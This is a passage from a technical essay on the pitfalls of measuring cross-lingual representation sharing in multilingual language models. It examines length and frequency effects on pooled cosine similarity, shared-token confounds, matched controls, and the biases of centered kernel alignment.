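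Mitra and Kumar draw the opposite conclusion, that the effect grows in proportion to anisotropy, which they measure by *ρ*. But *ρ* is the ratio of noise to common mean, so it falls as anisotropy rises. They also tested CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space, by comparing 400 captions of varying length with a single image of random noise. Under mean pooling, caption length explained less than 1% of the variance in the similarity scores. They attribute this to a small *ρ*, reasoning that CLIP's vectors are less anisotropic than a language model's, but lower anisotropy would make *ρ* large.

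A very large *ρ* could also produce a flat result, as in the first row of the table, but without a measured value of *ρ*, the CLIP test can't count as a confirmed prediction. The formula also assumes that both inputs have the same mean vector, and there is no reason to expect that of a caption and an image. Last-token pooling involves no averaging, but it did not make the score independent of length. When Mitra and Kumar used the vector of the caption's final token, which is CLIP's normal method, length explained 21% of the variance.

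They make the same mix-up when they advise reducing anisotropy to lower *ρ*. Removing part of the common mean raises *ρ*, which can make the length effect larger in a highly anisotropic model. In the table, the difference grows from 0.0007 in the bottom row to 0.059 in the row for 0.50. Removing the mean completely does eliminate the length effect for unrelated texts, which then score 0 on average at every length.

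Even after complete centering, the scores of translations still depend on length. Suppose every token of a sentence also carries a vector *s* for the sentence's meaning, and the translation's tokens carry the same *s*. After centering, *s* takes the place of *μ* in the formula. If *s* has length 10 and the noise is as before, two 100-token translations score 0.71 and two 30-token translations score 0.42, although the sentences in each pair have exactly the same meaning. The same model would therefore look less multilingual on a dataset of short sentences.

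### What the regressions establish

Mitra and Kumar also measured the relation between length and similarity in real models. Their main dataset has 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Some earlier work had claimed that code models process other programming languages in a form close to Python, so Mitra and Kumar calculated "Python proximity", a language's similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the remaining languages. They tried to predict this value from the length ratio, the smallest token count divided by the largest.

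The length ratio alone explained 72% of the variance in CodeLlama-7B, 75% in its Python-specialised version, 67% in CodeLlama-13B and 52% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Adding the proportion of shared tokens and a measure of how deeply the code was nested made almost no difference. In a natural-language test of Mistral-7B on 442 English–French and 428 English–German sentence pairs, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for French and 33% for German.

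These correlations are strong, but all the pairs were translations or solutions to the same problem. A poor translation that leaves out a clause will be too short and will also differ in meaning. A one-line Python solution may use a different method from a thirty-line Java one. In both cases the length ratio would correlate with similarity even if the metric were insensitive to length. Mitra and Kumar respond that the relation largely disappears when they use CKA instead of cosine. A more direct test would include unrelated pairs with the same token counts. If their scores rose as much with length, content could not explain the rise.

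A bigger problem for Mitra and Kumar's argument is that their formula implies the opposite effect. They say that Python and English look like central languages because tokenizers encode them in few tokens. But in the synthetic setting, a 30-token text scores 0.55 against a 100-token text, while two 100-token texts score 0.71. A language with short encodings should therefore look less similar to the other languages than they do to each other. The regression result fits this, since Python proximity was higher when the token counts were closer to equal. Under the formula, differences in length would tend to hide a special role for English or Python.

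Languages that tokenizers split into many pieces benefit. According to a 2023 study by Petrov and colleagues, which Mitra and Kumar cite, the same sentence can take 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English. If random tokens in a model have an average cosine of 0.5, a 20-token English sentence would score 0.96 against an unrelated 30-token French sentence, and 0.97 against an unrelated sentence in a language that needs 100 tokens. The second language would look slightly better aligned with English because the tokenizer splits its sentence into more tokens.

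Reducing two lengths to one ratio is also risky, because the formula depends on both lengths. In the synthetic experiment as described, one text has 100 tokens and the other has 100/*r*, with *r* between 0.3 and 1. Taken literally, this means the second text has 100 to 333 tokens, and the most unequal pairs would score highest (0.79, against 0.71 for equal lengths). If the second text has 100*r* tokens instead, the most unequal pairs would score lowest, even though the ratios are the same. A researcher who wants to adjust for length should use both token counts, for instance through the sum 1/*m* + 1/*n*, which determines the score when *ρ* is small compared with the lengths.

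### Whether the "English pivot" studies used pooled cosine

Two influential studies argue that multilingual models work in a space closer to English than to other languages. Mitra and Kumar say that both studies need to be re-examined because they rest on mean-pooled cosine, but the studies' published methods don't fit that description.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, relied mainly on the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a probability for each token in the vocabulary. They gave Llama-2 models prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, and examined the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Around the middle layers, the English word "flower" became much more probable than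 the correct Chinese word, which overtook it only near the end. This analysis doesn't average over tokens or compare parallel sentences, so the length formula doesn't apply to it.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, also used the logit lens, but on four models generating whole sentences. In Mandarin, the English equivalent of a generated word appeared in the middle layers for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. They also added "steering vectors" to the hidden states to push the output towards a topic, and vectors computed from English text worked better than those computed from the output language. The cosine similarities they report are between steering vectors for the same concept in different languages. A steering vector is a difference between hidden states, for example between those for "love" and "hate", so much of the common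 mean has already cancelled out.

Length can still complicate such work. Schut and colleagues list differing token counts as a limitation, because causal tracing, another of their methods, compares prompts token by token. But the formula for pooled cosine applies to work that averages hidden states and reports the raw cosine, so it gives no reason to doubt the main findings of either study.

### Word frequency

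The best evidence on frequency concerns single words in English and suggests that similarity scores are too low. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. The team computed the cosine between the word's two vectors in English BERT and estimated how often the word occurred in BERT's training data.

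More frequent words had lower cosines. Frequency explained 13% of the variance among pairs with the same meaning and 14% among pairs with different meanings. The relation held with controls for the word's number of dictionary senses, its part of speech and whether it had the same form in both sentences. Among the most frequent tenth of the examples, the experts judged 54% to have the same meaning, while a cosine threshold chosen on training data classified 25% that way. A second dataset, in which people had rated pairs of words from 1 to 10, gave a similar result for pairs of different words.

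To find out why, Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing each word's ten vectors. The radius correlated with the logarithm of frequency at 0.62, so the vectors of common words tend to be more spread out. Common words also have more senses on average, but frequency still helped to predict the radius when the number of senses was included as a predictor. The team gives a geometric argument for why a larger ball should lower the cosine, but it covers only two dimensions and doesn't explain why occurrences of the same word are less similar to each other when the word is frequent.

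Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, proposed a correction. They found that a word's average vector in BERT tends to be longer if the word is more frequent, and they reduce the lengths in the denominator of the cosine accordingly:

$$\cos_\alpha(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\alpha(\psi_x)\;\|y\|\,\alpha(\psi_y)},\qquad \alpha(\psi)=1+m\,(b-\log\psi)$$

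Here *ψ* is the word's frequency, and *m* and *b* are constants fitted to human judgements, with separate values for function words such as "the". For other words, the fitted values give an *α* of about 0.957 at a log-frequency of 15, which would raise a cosine of 0.50 between two occurrences of the same word to 0.55. The correction roughly halved the slope of the relation between frequency and cosine. On new examples, it raised the share of same-meaning pairs identified from 75% to 84%, but lowered the share of "same meaning" predictions that were correct from 64% to 61%.

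The correction works better as an empirical adjustment than as an explanation, because cosine similarity ignores vector length, so longer vectors alone can't lower it. The correction also isn't ready for use between languages. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues tested it on one English model and note that languages with richer word forms might need a different correction. A cross-lingual version would need frequency counts and fitted constants for each language.

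Word frequency could raise the score, which would be a more serious problem for a test of sharing. Translations tend to match in frequency. For example, "water" and "eau" are both common, while "photosynthesis" and "photosynthèse" are both rare. If hidden states in both languages have a direction that encodes how common the vocabulary is, translations will agree along that direction even if the model doesn't relate their meanings.

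For example, suppose each centered sentence vector has two parts, each of length 1. The first part points one way for everyday vocabulary and the opposite way for technical vocabulary. The second part represents the content and is at right angles to the content part of every other sentence, including the translation. If a sentence and its translation always have the same type of vocabulary, they score 0.5. A randomly chosen French sentence scores 0.5 or −0.5, depending on its vocabulary, and the average is 0 if the two types are equally common. Translations therefore score higher than random pairs on average, which satisfies the semantic hub inequality even though the model shares no content between languages. This advantage disappears when the random French sentences have the same type of vocabulary as the original sentence.

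Such a direction is plausible, since Macocco and colleagues found coordinates that favour very common words. But the argument is still an inference, because both studies of frequency and cosine used only English BERT, and there seems to be no direct evidence that matching frequency brings translations closer together. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and in plain-language text it may be partly offset because cosine tends to understate the similarity of common words. A frequency-matched control accounts for both effects, since translations and non-translations are then distorted in the same way.

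### Shared tokens

A sentence and its translation can also share tokens. If every word, number and full stop is one token, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1903 and 1911." has 11 tokens and its French translation, "Marie Curie a reçu le prix Nobel en 1903 et 1911.", has 12. Six tokens appear in both: "Marie", "Curie", "Nobel", "1903", "1911" and the full stop.

A model could give each token a fixed vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other tokens. These vectors would encode only which tokens are identical. With mean pooling, the cosine between the two sentences would be 6/√(11 × 12), or 0.52. The unrelated sentence "Le train part à midi." shares only the full stop with the English one, and their cosine would be 0.12. The model would therefore satisfy the semantic hub inequality by a wide margin, even though its vectors encode nothing about meaning in either language.

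In real models, a shared token enters the first layer with the same vector in both languages. Later layers add context, so the influence of shared tokens should weaken towards the middle of the network. Cognates, related words with similar spelling, can have the same effect if the tokenizer splits them into shared fragments. The problem is largest between languages with the same script. When Wendler and colleagues dropped words that began with the same token as their English equivalent, they were left with 56 French words, compared with 104 German and 115 Russian ones. Schut and colleagues had to mark words such as "water", spelled the same in Dutch and English, as uninformative about which language the model was using.

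Holmström and colleagues compared four metrics of cross-lingual sharing across 21 models, and all four correlated moderately, at about 0.33 to 0.41, with the overlap between the languages' token vocabularies. Shared tokens could explain this by inflating the scores directly. But languages that share many tokens also tend to be related, with similar grammar and vocabulary, which may well make it easier for a model to represent them in common.

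The team also checked whether overlap explained the correlation between sharing scores and zero-shot transfer to individual languages. For a score based on how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages, controlling for overlap with English lowered the correlation only from 0.73 to 0.70. For CKA averaged over all language pairs, the correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.11. The effect of overlap therefore depends on the metric.

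Mitra and Kumar found that shared tokens had almost no effect on Python proximity, but this is weak evidence about natural language. For English–French and English–German, they used only sentence pairs with at least three tokens in common, so they had no pairs with fewer shared tokens for comparison.

Shared tokens can also contribute to real sharing. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) trained models while controlling which tokens two languages shared, then compared each shared token's middle-layer vectors across the two languages. When the languages shared all their common tokens, tokens with similar meanings in both had much more similar vectors than "false friends" such as "part", which can mean "departs" in French. So by the middle layers, how similarly the models represented a shared token in the two languages depended on whether its meanings were similar.

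Researchers still disagree about whether token overlap helps models overall. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites early work in which overlap improved zero-shot transfer, and later work in which separate tokenizers did better or overlap harmed performance on syntax. Its own results suggest that overlap can help languages share mechanisms, but it describes this evidence as too weak to settle the question. If shared tokens help a model learn a common space, a control that removes every effect of overlap will also remove some of what the researcher wants to measure.

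Shared tokens can produce the opposite error in a test of strong alignment, which checks whether a model represents a sentence as more similar to its translation than to unrelated sentences in the same language. Two unrelated English sentences often share "the", "in" and "and", while an English sentence and its Swahili translation share none of these. This overlap biases the comparison against the translation and could be part of the reason a model fails the test.

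### Building matched non-translations

A researcher can control for all three properties by choosing the unrelated French sentence *u* in the semantic hub inequality so that it has as many tokens as the translation *f*, similarly common words, and as many tokens in common with the English sentence *e* as *f* does. The researcher then subtracts the similarity of *e* and *u* from the similarity of *e* and *f*, and averages the difference over many sentences. Since *e* appears in both similarities, the English and French sentences don't need to have the same length.

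**Length.** The researcher should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test, and count only those that enter the average. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) does this for whole languages by comparing average token counts on parallel FLORES text, and a table of such averages is worth reporting in any study. Individual sentences need an exact match in length when they are short, but can differ by a few tokens when they are long. According to the formula, if random tokens have an average cosine of 0.86, replacing a 12-token control with a 10-token one lowers its expected score by about 0.0014, while going from 30 tokens to 28 lowers it by about 0.0002.

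If exact matches are scarce, the researcher can run the model on the full sentences, draw the same number of hidden states at random from each, and average only those. Repeating the draw several times reduces the noise from sampling. Random sampling is better than truncating every sentence to a fixed number of tokens, because word order differs between languages, so the first ten tokens of a sentence may not cover the same content as the first ten of its translation.

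**Frequency.** Because *f* and *u* are both French, the researcher needs only one French frequency list and does not have to compare word frequencies across languages. Most models' training data is not public, so the list has to come from a substitute such as Wikipedia. Matching the proportion of words in several frequency bands is safer than matching the average frequency, because a sentence with many function words and one very rare term can have the same average as a sentence of moderately common words. Rare words tend to break into more tokens, so the researcher should check the token counts again after matching.

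**Shared tokens.** A simple measure for a pair of sentences is the Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct tokens that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. It is 6/17 (0.35) for the Curie sentence and its translation, and 1/16 (0.06) for the Curie sentence and the one about the train. *One Form to Transfer Them All* uses a version for whole languages that weights tokens by frequency and corrects for punctuation, rare tokens and passages in another language. Punctuation also needs separate attention in sentence pairs, because a full stop counts as overlap in nearly every pair and in some models affects the similarity score far more than an ordinary word does.

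Overlap is the hardest property to match, since few unrelated sentences happen to mention the same people and years. One option is to write controls that do. "Marie Curie a dîné chez les Nobel en 1903 et 1911." ("Marie Curie dined at the Nobels' in 1903 and 1911") has 12 tokens, six of which also appear in the English sentence. The model that only matches identical tokens gives it a score of 0.52, the same as the translation. Another option is to lower the translation's overlap by replacing its names and numbers with others of the same token length. If the translation still scores well above the control, identical tokens are not the main reason. A simpler check is to repeat the test with a language in another script, though digits and some punctuation may still be the same.

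A written control also shares part of its meaning with the original, because both sentences are about Marie Curie and the same two years. A model with a common space should place them fairly close together, so the remaining difference is a conservative estimate of sharing. It therefore helps to use two controls, one matched only for length and frequency and the other also matched for shared tokens. The gap between their scores shows how much of the apparent sharing could come from the names and numbers.

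Matching on all three properties can leave few usable sentences. A larger pool of French text helps, but it should come from the same genre. Even then, *f* and *u* may differ in style if a translator produced *f* and a French journalist wrote *u*. The researcher should report how many sentences were matched, and the average length, word frequency and token overlap of translations and controls after matching. Sentences full of names will often drop out, and the result then applies only to the kind of sentence that remains.

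Regression avoids discarding data. The researcher computes the cosine for all translations and a large sample of unrelated pairs, then predicts it from an indicator for "is a translation", 1/*m* + 1/*n*, the difference in frequency and the token overlap. The coefficient of the indicator estimates the advantage of translations with the other properties held fixed. Frequency has to be on a comparable scale in both languages, such as a percentile within each language. Because each sentence appears in many pairs, the researcher should estimate uncertainty by resampling sentences. Treating the pairs as independent would overstate the precision of the estimate. The regression assumes that the effects have a simple form and add up, and it can't correct for overlap if almost no unrelated pair shares as many tokens as a typical translation. In that case, only sentences written or edited to share more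 tokens can provide the comparison.

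## Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares English sentences with each other, compares their French translations with each other, and measures how well the two sets of comparisons agree. Unlike the semantic hub inequality, it never compares an English sentence with French ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues popularised CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing separate networks, whose coordinates have no common meaning. Other researchers then applied it to two languages inside one model, where the coordinates do have a common meaning that CKA ignores.

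### Building the score

Suppose we have *n* pairs of parallel English and French sentences, and we pool each sentence into a vector with *d* coordinates. Let *X* be the matrix whose rows are the English vectors and *Y* the matrix whose rows are the French ones, in the same order.

We first center the features. For each coordinate, we subtract its average over the English sentences from *X* and its average over the French sentences from *Y*. Next we form two tables, *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ. Each has *n* rows and *n* columns, and the entry *K*ᵢⱼ is the inner product of English sentences *i* and *j*. To compare the tables, we multiply matching entries and add up the products. Finally, we divide by the size of each table:

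$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The CKA score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each read as one long vector. Since the tables come from inner products, the score can't be negative, and it reaches 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. This version is called linear CKA. Other versions replace the inner product with another similarity function, but nearly everyone uses the linear one, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024).

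The three English dots from the drawing in the first section lay at 0, 10 and 21 cm. Their mean is 10.33, so their centered positions are −10.33, −0.33 and 10.67, which gives this table:

| | Cat sleeping | Dog sleeping | Dog barking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat sleeping | 106.8 | 3.4 | −110.2 |
| Dog sleeping | 3.4 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Dog barking | −110.2 | −3.6 | 113.8 |

In one version of the drawing, the French dots lie on a vertical line 50 cm to the right, at heights 0, 10 and 21. Their table is identical to the English one, so CKA is 1, even though the French cat sentence's dot is the closest French dot to all three English dots.

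In another version, the French dots lie at −4, 10 and 17 cm, and the sleeping dog has a different nearest neighbour in each language, but CKA is still 0.95. The outer dots produce the largest entries, which are similar in both languages, so the difference in the middle dot hardly affects the total.

### What the score ignores

A constant offset between the languages never affects CKA, because CKA includes the per-language centering discussed for cosine similarity. Multiplying all the French vectors by the same number doesn't change CKA either, because the factor cancels in the division. Rotating or reflecting them also leaves it unchanged. If *W* is the matrix of a rotation or reflection, then *WW*ᵀ is the identity matrix, so the new table (*YW*)(*YW*)ᵀ equals the old one, *YY*ᵀ.

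CKA does change under other invertible linear maps, such as stretching one coordinate. Suppose the English vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and the French vectors are the same except that the second coordinate is ten times as large. We could recover either set exactly from the other, but their CKA is only 0.71.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity index should not be invariant to all invertible linear maps. With 4,096 coordinates and only 1,012 sentences, such a map can turn almost any arrangement of the English sentences into almost any other, so an index that ignored all of these maps would give nearly every pair of datasets the same score.

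CKA can test whether two languages' representations are arranged in a similar pattern, but not whether they occupy the same part of the space, because shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling all of one language's representations doesn't change the score.

### Fitted rotations

Two models' representations can form similar patterns even when their positions differ greatly. In the single-language models that Zhou, Salhan and colleagues compared, rotation raised translation retrieval from 0.2% to 88.7% but left CKA unchanged at 0.713.

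To find the rotation, they solved what statisticians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$W^{*}=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\|XW-Y\|_F^2$$

The solution is *W*\* = *UV*ᵀ, where *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *X*ᵀ*Y*. The experiment used about 5,000 parallel sentences per language pair, with 80% for fitting the rotation and the rest as candidates in the search for translations. When the training sentences were added to the candidates, accuracy was 77.5%.

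A more flexible map, which could also stretch and shift the vectors, brought them closer to their targets and raised CKA from 0.713 to 0.762. But retrieval was worse than with the plain rotation, at 81.4%. A researcher choosing between the two maps by CKA would have picked the one that found fewer translations.

A further experiment tested whether one model could use another's vectors. The team gave the German model a prompt about the capital of one country and replaced its hidden states at the country's name with the English model's hidden states for another country. With the rotation applied, this replacement made the other country's capital more probable in 85% of cases. The rate was 98% with the German model's own hidden states for the other country, and about 50% with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. Across five target languages, the rotation succeeded in 66 to 85%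 of cases, while unrotated vectors did worse than chance.

The paper describes the German result as flipping the prediction, but the measure only requires the other answer to become more probable. For each language, the team also started the replacement at whichever layer gave the best result, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Even so, the second model could use the vectors only after the rotation, and CKA gives the same score before and after it.

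The gap can also be large within a single multilingual model. In *Representational Isomorphism and Alignment of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2024) prompted LLaMA2-7B to give the meaning of a sentence in one word, and used the last layer's hidden state at the final token as the sentence's vector. They tested seven languages and counted a search for a sentence's translation as successful if the translation was among the five nearest candidates. The success rate was 0.25 with raw vectors and 0.71 after a rotation fitted on a different dataset.

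Those prompts were in the same language as the sentence. When all the prompts were in English, the success rate was 0.86 without rotation and 0.90 with it, so the prompt language affected shared position more than the rotation did. The last layer is also where a model prepares to produce a word in a particular language, so the gap may well be smaller in the middle layers.

### A close fit at the embeddings

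*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) found that two models can have very similar token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, but much less similar representations in later layers. The study trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, and compared how pairs of models represent the same 1,000 English concepts. The comparison involves no translation, so any difference must come from the training.

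For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 3,000 other English words. They then measured where each concept falls along the line from one end to the other of 50 contrasts, such as red against white. After subtracting the difference between English-only models trained from different random seeds, the average absolute difference between the two models' values was 0.014 for token embeddings and 0.386 for hidden states. Comparing only the embeddings would have suggested that the second language made almost no difference.

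The fitted rotation doesn't affect this result. It turns the concepts and the contrast lines together, so each concept keeps its place along each line, and the difference is 0.386 whether the team fitted the rotation to the embeddings or to the hidden states. The experiment therefore compares patterns, as CKA does, and shows that a shared pattern at one layer doesn't guarantee a shared pattern at another.

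Other measures of pattern make the effect look smaller or even reverse it. The difference in pairwise cosines between concepts rose from 0.014 in the embeddings to 0.042 in the hidden states, but disagreement about each concept's 25 nearest neighbours fell from 0.029 to 0.015. This may be partly because differences along a contrast line grow with vector length, while cosines and cosine-based neighbour lists don't. When Mukherjee and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length, the differences still peaked in the middle layers, so length doesn't explain that peak, though it could still account for some of the jump from 0.014 to 0.386.

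The team trained only one model for each combination of second language and training condition, so the results for individual languages are uncertain. The results also can't show how two languages relate inside one model. Still, given these results, a claim that "the models have the same pattern" needs to specify the layer and the measure.

### Why unrelated vectors score high

If we shuffle the French dots in the drawing to pair each English sentence with a random French one, the average CKA over all six orders is 0.5. Three sentences are too few for chance agreement to cancel out, and with hidden states even a thousand may not be enough.

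To see why, suppose that every coordinate in *X* and *Y* is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. A sentence's inner product with itself is then about *d*. Its inner product with any other sentence averages 0, with a variance of *d*. In the numerator of CKA, the *n* diagonal entries contribute about *d*² each, and the products off the diagonal cancel, which leaves *nd*². Under the square roots, nothing cancels, because the entries are squared. The diagonal contributes *nd*² and the roughly *n*² other entries contribute *d* each. Therefore

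$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

For 4,096 coordinates and 1,012 sentences (the size of a common FLORES test set), the CKA score is 0.80, even though the vectors are pure noise. The two similarity tables have only one feature in common, which is that every sentence is similar to itself.

Murphy and colleagues give a version of this formula for matrices of different widths. They also compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. By their formula, the score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, so a wide layer can look more similar than a narrow one simply because it is wider. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that such scores stay above zero for independent data and proposes calibrating them against shuffled pairings.

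Real hidden states don't spread evenly over all their coordinates, and this lowers the chance score. What matters is the effective dimension,

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the *λ*ᵢ are the variances along the principal components. If all *d* variances are equal, *γ* is *d*. If one is much larger than the rest combined, *γ* is close to 1. Running through the derivation again with unequal variances gives *γ*/(*n* + *γ*) in place of *d*/(*n* + *d*).

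| Effective dimension | 100 sentences | 1,012 sentences | 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

For a given dataset we don't need the approximation. The average CKA over all possible reorderings of the French sentences is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1}$$

if we calculate *γ* from the centered data themselves, as the square of the table's diagonal sum divided by the sum of its squared entries. For the three dots on a line, *γ* is 1 in each language, which gives 1/2 as before.

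When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences, their average score fell from 0.70 to 0.15 with mean pooling, from 0.76 to 0.18 with position-weighted pooling, and from 0.36 to 0.03 for individual words. Comparing words gives many more rows than comparing sentences, so we should expect a lower chance score. The lower chance score explains only part of the lower score for words, because the gap above chance is also smaller (0.34, compared with 0.54 and 0.58 for the two pooling methods).

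These gaps are far too large to be a small-sample effect. But shuffling also breaks the match in length, topic and names between a sentence and its translation, which could account for some of the gap.

### Debiased estimators and a distance

The usual correction removes the diagonal, where each sentence meets itself. Let *K̃* and *L̃* be the tables of *uncentered* inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let *k*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ be the sums of their rows. The corrected comparison is

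$$\hat H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}+\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\sum_i l_i}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right]$$

The last two terms perform the centering. Debiased CKA is *Ĥ*(*K*, *L*) divided by the square root of *Ĥ*(*K*, *K*) *Ĥ*(*L*, *L*). It averages about 0 for unrelated data and can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues showed how much debiasing CKA can change a conclusion. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people viewing 720 images in a scanner (fMRI) or 1,854 images under magnetic sensors (MEG). Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. For MEG, it was the same whether the recordings were in the right order or shuffled. Debiased CKA was zero for the random and shuffled data, and with the right order it was slightly positive for fMRI and still about zero for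 MEG. The MEG scores from ordinary CKA could therefore have been mistaken for evidence that networks and brains represent images alike.

Debiased CKA can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, consider recordings that capture only some of the neurons in a brain region. If we observe *Q* neurons in each of two regions, and both regions have effective dimension *γ*, debiased CKA is on average about

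$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{\gamma-1}{Q}}$$

times its true value. In one of their simulations, *γ* was 300 and *Q* was 200. Two perfectly aligned regions would then score about 0.40. Their estimator also leaves out the terms in which a neuron meets itself, and it recovered the true value of 1 in the simulations.

Researchers who study language models can usually read every coordinate of a hidden state, so they rarely need this second correction. It matters if they keep only a random subset of the coordinates to save memory.

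The word "debiased" also promises slightly too much. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. The corrected parts are unbiased, but their ratio is not. The team therefore studies the squared distance between the two centered tables, after dividing each by its number of coordinates, which does have an unbiased estimator. For *M* sentences and *N* coordinates in each set, the variance of this estimate is at most a constant times

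$$D^2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{M}+\frac{2}{N}$$

where *D* is the true distance. The bound doesn't get worse as the inputs become more complex, which is good news for anyone who hopes to characterise all of French with a few thousand sentences.

Xiong and colleagues don't claim that the distance is better than CKA in general, and for comparing languages it has the drawback of being sensitive to vector length. If the French vectors had exactly the English pattern but were twice as long, every entry in the French table would be four times as large. CKA would be 1, but the distance would be three times the size of the English table. Whether that counts as a difference between the languages depends on whether vector length affects the later layers.

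None of these corrections affects how CKA weighs the different directions in the data, which can cause larger errors than a small sample.

### Dominant directions and the Normformer case

CKA can be written as a sum over principal components. Let *u*ᵢ list the English sentences' positions along the *i*-th English component, scaled to length 1, and let *v*ⱼ do the same for the French sentences and the *j*-th French component. If *λ*ᵢ and *μ*ⱼ are the variances along these components, then

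$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Variance enters twice, once from each language. A pair of components with ten times the variance therefore gets a hundred times the weight.

Suppose each language has one component with variance 100 and a hundred more with variance 1 each. If the large components are unrelated across the languages but the hundred small ones match perfectly, CKA is 100/10,100, or about 0.01. If the large ones match perfectly and the small ones are all unrelated, CKA is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. In both cases, the languages share half of their variance.

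*Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (Del and Fishel, 2022) contains what looks like a real example. Del and Fishel trained three versions of XLM-R from scratch on 50 million sentences in English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differed only in where they normalized (rescaled) the hidden states within each layer. One of them, Normformer, has extra normalization steps.

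All three models performed about equally well on XNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. After training only on English, the Normformer version scored 0.79 in English, 0.72 in French and 0.71 in Bulgarian. The other two both scored 0.72 in French, and they scored 0.70 and 0.72 in Bulgarian. CKA between English and the other languages was fairly high at every layer of these two models. In Normformer, it rose over the early layers, dropped sharply in the middle and stayed near zero from layer 6 to layer 12.

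Those layers still preserved the correspondence between the languages. Del and Fishel took an English sentence's mean-pooled vector and searched 10,000 French vectors for the nearest one by cosine similarity. The nearest vector was the translation more than half the time, compared with once in 10,000 attempts for random guessing. They got the same CKA result after retraining the model from a different random start. CKA also stayed low in layers 6 to 11 after training on XNLI, so the model's later changes don't explain the mismatch.

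SVCCA and PWCCA, two related metrics that don't weight by variance in the same way, gave values of about 0.5 to 0.8 for the same layers, which suggests that CKA's weighting is responsible for its low scores. Del and Fishel say the largest components within each language may make the denominator too big, but they did not test this. A simple test would be to delete the largest component from each language and recompute CKA. If the score jumped, as it would from 0.01 to 1 in the example above, that would show that a single dominant component had been masking the similarity of the others.

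A researcher who relied on CKA alone would have reported that Normformer stops sharing representations halfway through the network. To address this, Del and Fishel propose an index that correlates each coordinate with itself across the two languages.

The same weighting can produce a false positive. For example, 1,000 pairs of unrelated sentences whose vectors have an effective dimension of 50 give a CKA of about 0.05. Adding one pair in which both vectors are 20 times as long as the others raises CKA to about 0.8. Outliers of this size are plausible in models with massive activations, so it is worth checking whether the score stays high when the few sentences with the largest diagonal entries are removed.

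### The multilingual BERT dispute

Before the Normformer experiment, researchers had reached opposite conclusions about one model, multilingual BERT. In 2019, Singh and colleagues reported that its representations of different languages move apart deeper in the network. Conneau and colleagues (2020) and Muller and colleagues (2021) reported that they move together and separate only moderately towards the end. Muller and colleagues called this pattern "first align, then predict".

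The two sides' methods differed at two steps. Singh and colleagues used PWCCA, while the others used CKA. PWCCA is based on canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each language, along which sentences and their translations correlate most strongly. PWCCA then averages these correlations, weighting each by how much of the data its direction accounts for.

They also pooled differently. Singh and colleagues represented each sentence by the hidden state of the CLS token, a special token that BERT places at the start of every input, while Muller and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens.

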